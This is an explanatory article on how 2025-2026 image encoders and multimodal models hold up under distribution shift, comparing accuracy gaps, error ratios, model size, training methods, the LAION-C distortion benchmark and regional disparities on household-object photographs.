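An image encoder turns a picture into a vector that a simple classifier can use. Three of the strongest appeared in 2025. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) and Perception Encoder (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) learn to match images with captions, as CLIP does, while DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) learns from images without captions. Kisel and colleagues still used DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 for comparison in 2026.

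Siméoni and colleagues also compared the encoders by training linear probes on ImageNet and testing them on the shifted sets. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes two other large encoders.

| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 6.7 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
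| Perception Encoder | 2 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 | 87.9 | 79.3 | 64.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| Web-DINO | 7 | 85.9 | 77.1 | 64.0 | 75.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 |

The three leading encoders score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each include only 200 of ImageNet's classes, and ObjectNet includes only 113. For a ResNet-50, subtracting the ImageNet-R score from the score on all ImageNet classes would understate the loss by about 16 points. Measuring the gap fairly requires ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes, which model developers seldom publish.

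Zero-shot scores are also harder to interpret because evaluators can adapt the captions to each test. For ImageNet-R, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) used captions that reveal the kind of shift by starting with "This is an artistic rendering of".

The gap and error ratio are meaningful for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch because both cover all 1,000 classes. The last column gives effective robustness in percentage points, calculated from the line that Baek and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2 scores.

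| Network | ImageNetV2 gap | ImageNetV2 error ratio | Sketch gap | Sketch error ratio | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 12.5 | 1.29 | 44.5 | 2.02 | +0.1 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 10.7 | 1.63 | – | – | 0.0 |
| DINOv3 | 7.0 | 1.60 | 17.1 | 2.47 | +2.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 7.7 | 1.72 | 17.4 | 2.63 | +0.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.5 | 1.69 | 17.3 | 2.59 | +1.2 |
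| EVA-CLIP | 8.6 | 1.71 | 23.9 | 2.98 | +0.5 |
| Web-DINO | 8.8 | 1.62 | 21.9 | 2.55 | +1.0 |

DINOv3 loses about a third fewer points on ImageNetV2 than PNASNet did, but its error ratio is almost the same. On sketches, the gap has fallen from 44.5 points for AlexNet to about 17, but the ratio has risen. All five encoders have positive effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but ordinary networks also scatter around the line by about a point. The line is also uncertain near 89% accuracy because few ordinary networks are that accurate.

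### One family at several sizes

Comparing encoders from different teams mixes up the effect of size with the effects of everything else the teams did differently. Tschannen and colleagues published SigLIP 2 in several sizes, all trained on the same collection of 10 billion web images. The table shows zero-shot results with input images of 256 by 256 pixels.

| Version | Parameters (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap | Error ratio | Effective robustness | ObjectNet |
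|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, coarse patches | 0.09 | 74.0 | 66.9 | 7.1 | 1.27 | +5.1 | 66.1 |
| B | 0.09 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 6.6 | 1.32 | +4.9 | 74.5 |
| L | 0.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 5.7 | 1.33 | +5.1 | 83.0 |
| So400m | 0.4 | 83.4 | 77.8 | 5.6 | 1.34 | +4.9 | 84.8 |
| g | 1 | 84.5 | 79.2 | 5.3 | 1.34 | +4.9 | 87.1 |

(The coarse version of B divides an image into 64 patches instead of 256.)

On ImageNetV2, the larger versions lose fewer points and have a slightly higher error ratio. Their effective robustness stays at about 5 points, so they lie on a line roughly parallel to the ordinary one. The B versions had an extra round of training on examples chosen with the help of a larger model, so they are a poor guide to the effect of size. But the pattern is the same from L to g, where the training was much more similar.

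MetaCLIP, another family in the comparison by Tschannen and colleagues, behaves similarly. From its smallest to its largest version, the gap falls from 8.1 to 6.4 points and the error ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.33, while effective robustness stays between 4.6 and 5.1 points.

The 5 points above the trend come mostly from using SigLIP 2 zero-shot. With a linear classifier that Siméoni and colleagues trained on ImageNet, the largest version was only 1.2 points above the trend. As with CLIP, fitting the model to ImageNet raised its accuracy more on ImageNet than on ImageNetV2.

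The transformers that Google trained on its labelled JFT images may be an exception. Siméoni and colleagues list their scores for reference. The gap fell from 7.7 points for ViT-G, which has about 2 billion parameters, to 6.3 points for ViT-22B, which has 22 billion. The error ratio fell from 1.70 to 1.60, and effective robustness rose from 1.0 to 2.2 points. However, the JFT collection also grew over the same period, and a rise of about one point in effective robustness is small next to the usual scatter.

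### Larger gains on harder tests

Size appears to matter more on ObjectNet. From the smallest to the largest SigLIP 2 version, accuracy rises by two points on ObjectNet for each point gained on ImageNet. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, found a rate of about 1.5 across 98 varied models.

Siméoni and colleagues scored more model sizes, this time with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. As *CanViT* (2026) points out, they scored the smaller DINOv3 versions only on the corrected ImageNet labels from Beyer and colleagues. The gap and ratio below compare those scores with the ObjectNet scores. Because ImageNet and ObjectNet don't cover the same classes, only the changes from one size to another are informative.

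| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | ImageNet, corrected labels | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ObjectNet gap | ObjectNet error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 S | 0.02 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 | 36.1 | 3.8 |
| DINOv3 B | 0.09 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 L | 0.3 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| DINOv3 H+ | 0.8 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| DINOv3 7B | 6.7 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 79.0 | 11.4 | 2.2 |
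| SigLIP 2 B | 0.09 | 89.3 | 80.6 | 66.9 | 22.4 | 3.1 |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 75.0 | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 1 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 78.6 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.09 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 57.9 | 29.6 | 3.4 |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 74.9 | 15.2 | 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder G | 2 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 10.2 | 2.1 |

In all three families, both the gap and the error ratio fall as the model grows. The largest DINOv3 model scores 28 points higher than the smallest on ObjectNet, but only 3.4 points higher on ImageNet. This is the best evidence that scale does more than raise both accuracies together.

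The falling ratio may be partly an artefact of label errors, which remain even in the corrected labels. Suppose 8 of every 100 ImageNet answers would be marked wrong however good the model was. DINOv3's other ImageNet errors would then have fallen from 5.0 to 1.6 per hundred, a factor of 3.1, while its ObjectNet errors fell from 49.1 to 21.0, a factor of 2.3. The ratio of ObjectNet errors to these other ImageNet errors would therefore have risen. The gap in percentage points shrinks with or without this assumption.

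The gains also level off. DINOv3 7B has eight times as many parameters as H+ but scores only 0.4 points higher on ObjectNet. The smaller DINOv3 versions were trained to imitate the 7B model (distillation), so they already benefit from its size. Networks of the same sizes trained without distillation might lag further behind.

### More parameters or better training

Larger models aren't always more accurate. EVA-CLIP has 18 times as many parameters as SigLIP 2 but is less accurate on all six tests in the first table. Web-DINO is about the same size as DINOv3 but scores 15.5 points lower on ImageNet-R. The original CLIP L is more than three times the size of the 86-million-parameter SigLIP 2 B, but with input images of 224 by 224 pixels it scores 2.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 and 3.7 lower on ObjectNet. The models in each comparison differ in data and training methods, so these results show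 only that size alone doesn't determine accuracy.

Bolya and colleagues changed only the training method, starting from a standard CLIP design with about 300 million parameters and keeping the 2.3 billion training images and the computing budget fixed. They measured robustness as the average zero-shot accuracy over ImageNet and its five shifted versions. Five changes, including a larger batch of images per training step and a higher final image resolution, raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points and the average by 5.0. Stronger data augmentation then raised the average by another 0.7 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better training techniques can improve robustness.

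Their figures don't establish a rise above the trend, though, because accuracy on these shifted tests usually climbs faster than accuracy on ImageNet. Richards and colleagues found that each point gained on ImageNet came with 1.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.4 to 1.5 on the sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. For ordinary networks more accurate than ResNet-50, Taori and colleagues had found a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A per ImageNet point. At those rates, a gain of 2.1 points on ImageNet would raise the six-test average by about 5 points with no change in effective robustness. The ImageNet-A rate is probably too high for models like these, so some of the improvement may still be above the trend.

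Bolya and colleagues also varied only the size, training models of three sizes, up to about 300 million parameters, with both the old method and the new one. Accuracy rose with size on every test, and on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A it rose distinctly faster with the new method. When they varied only the length of training, accuracy rose almost linearly on most tests. But they plot accuracy against size and training length, not against ImageNet accuracy, so these results don't show whether accuracy under shift rose faster than the trend predicts.

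To test data and size separately on a practical task, Siméoni and colleagues trained a second 7B model on 493 million satellite images, with nearly the same settings as the web version. They then used both models to estimate forest canopy height from satellite images. The table gives the average error in metres on images like those used to train the final predictor and on three shifted test sets.

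| Pretraining images | Parameters (billions) | Familiar data | Shifted set 1 | Shifted set 2 (NEON) | Shifted set 3 (São Paulo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 6.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Satellite | 6.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Satellite | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

Changing the pretraining images lowered the error on all four sets by roughly similar proportions. Using 22 times as many parameters made no difference on two sets, helped slightly in São Paulo and hurt slightly on the NEON data. The smaller model again learned from the larger one, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model trained directly could be equally good. The result agrees with *EarthShift*, in which satellite models lost about as much under shift whatever their size, and with the language models whose training text mattered far more than their size.

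### General multimodal models

Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o can classify photographs without ImageNet-specific training. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues gave several of these models the list of classes and asked them to label batches of images.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap | Error ratio | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
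|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 71.6 | 5.6 | 1.25 | 84.4 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 75.8 | −1.0 | 0.96 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9 | 69.8 | 4.1 | 1.16 | 71.4 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 54.5 | 8.4 | 1.23 | 70.4 | 57.4 |
| o4-mini | 55.9 | 47.0 | 8.9 | 1.20 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5 | 49.4 | 6.2 | 1.14 | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 65.1 | 47.1 |
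| Model Soups, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 90.9 | 84.2 | 6.7 | 1.74 | 95.5 | 74.2 |

The gaps are mostly similar to those of the image encoders, and the error ratios are lower because the models make many more mistakes on ImageNet itself. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so the table can't show the effect of scale. All seven models are also well behind those of late 2026.

Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. It might be unusually robust, but the measurements are probably not precise enough to show this. For example, o4-mini became more accurate when given fewer images at a time.

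Kisel and colleagues found that the scoring method can matter even more. LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, scored 43.4% on their ImageNet photographs when asked to choose from a list of all 1,000 classes. For 27% of the images, it gave an answer that wasn't on the list. It scored 62.0% when it could name the object freely and software found the closest class name. That difference of almost 19 points is more than twice any ImageNetV2 gap in the table. The same change lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points.

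Such models may also have seen the test images in training. Ramachandran and colleagues checked for this by testing the models on photographs that appeared online after the models' release. The models generalised well to these, which suggests that memorised test images don't explain their scores.

*AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot scores for models from late 2026 on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as completing jigsaws, counting points and folding shapes, with an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test set.

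| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 | 1.8 |

The more accurate models again have smaller gaps and higher error ratios. But "in-distribution" here means puzzles like those other models trained on. A model used zero-shot may score lower on the OOD puzzles only because those puzzles are harder.

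### Saturated tests and new distortions

The three leading encoders are between 81.4% and 81.6% accurate on ImageNetV2, too close for 10,000 images to separate them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that robustness tests from the ImageNet era have become saturated, and that high scores may reflect what models saw in training. It mainly criticises ImageNet-C, a synthetic test that adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression artefacts to ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues easily found images with similar flaws in LAION.

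The argument is weaker for the natural test sets. Accuracy is still only 72% on sketches and 80% on ObjectNet, so models can still improve, even if label errors account for some of the remaining mistakes. However, experiments that removed sketches and renditions from CLIP's training data showed that exposure to such images during training is a serious concern for those test sets.

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

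- rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures
- shifting strips of it sideways and changing their colours, like a digital glitch
- redrawing it as bent vertical lines
- covering it with geometric shapes
- covering it with stickers cut from other images
- brightening and darkening alternate squares, as on a chessboard

The benchmark applies each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs and reduces the task to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The distance between its image features and LAION's, measured to check that the distorted images were unfamiliar, was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

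A large transformer pretrained on LAION was 99.8% accurate on the undistorted photographs. On the distorted ones, its accuracy ranged from 88.2% with the chessboard pattern to 24.6% with stickers. After training on the distortions, it reached 97.8% with the chessboard pattern and 67.4% with stickers, so the distorted images still contained enough information to recognise many of the objects.

The size of these drops is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized transformer would do no better than guessing. The comparison with people is more informative. Nineteen students in a darkened laboratory classified a total of 11,400 distorted images. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to click on a class.

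The best of the 58 networks tested clearly beat the best student on stickers, geometric shapes and the chessboard pattern. On the other three distortions, people and networks were about equal, though people beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Older networks such as ResNets were far behind people on the mosaic, glitch and line images.

This is evidence that newer models have improved on more than the distortions they saw in training. But the comparison uses the best of 58 networks and the best of 19 people, chosen separately for each condition, which favours the larger group. The students also had far less time than the five people who kept their accuracy on ImageNetV2. Robustness to altered images has carried over poorly to natural shifts, so a high score on LAION-C doesn't mean a model will keep its accuracy in a new hospital or country.

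### The same objects in different parts of the world

ImageNet's photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, as *No Filter* (2024) notes. A stove or toothbrush may look different elsewhere. Richards and colleagues tested 98 models on two collections of household objects: DollarStreet, with 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and GeoDE, with 61,000 from six world regions. They measured regional disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions, usually Europe and Africa.

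For each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, accuracy on DollarStreet rose by 0.53 points, less than half the rate on ImageNetV2. DollarStreet accuracy rose almost twice as fast on photographs from Europe as on those from Africa, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

The tripling exaggerates the problem, because a model that recognises few objects anywhere can't have a large difference between regions. Among more capable models, the disparity grew modestly, from a ResNet average of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE to 17.0 and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in all regions, and ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the disparity. The findings are still evidence against the idea that larger models remove regional differences by themselves.

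Richards and colleagues then plotted disparity against model size and against the amount of training data. Neither larger models nor more training data was associated with a smaller disparity. On average, disparity was slightly larger with both, but the margins of error were too wide to establish a trend. The plots also don't isolate the effect of either factor, because the models differ in many other ways.

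Two results suggest that the choice of training data matters more than model size. A version of DINOv2 with only 86 million parameters, trained on curated data, had the smallest disparity on GeoDE, 2.5 points, but it still had a large disparity on DollarStreet. Tschannen and colleagues attribute SigLIP 2's improvement in fairness over its predecessor to a more diverse mixture of training data and methods for reducing bias, though they also changed much else about the training.

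Richards and colleagues took a transformer trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on photographs from DollarStreet.

| | DollarStreet accuracy | DollarStreet disparity | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 23.5% | 17.1 | 65.4% | 4.9 |
| With a retrained last layer | 76.8% | 5.5 | 77.0% | 1.6 |

Retraining only the last layer more than tripled accuracy on DollarStreet. Much of the original error therefore probably came from how ImageNet's classes map onto DollarStreet's labels, not from an inability to recognise the objects. This may also be why DollarStreet accuracy rose so slowly with ImageNet accuracy.

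The improvement on GeoDE is more persuasive because the network had not trained on any GeoDE photographs. The disparity there fell by two thirds with no increase in parameters. But Richards and colleagues didn't retrain a second network on household photographs from a single region, so some of the gain may come from learning about household objects rather than from seeing them in more countries.
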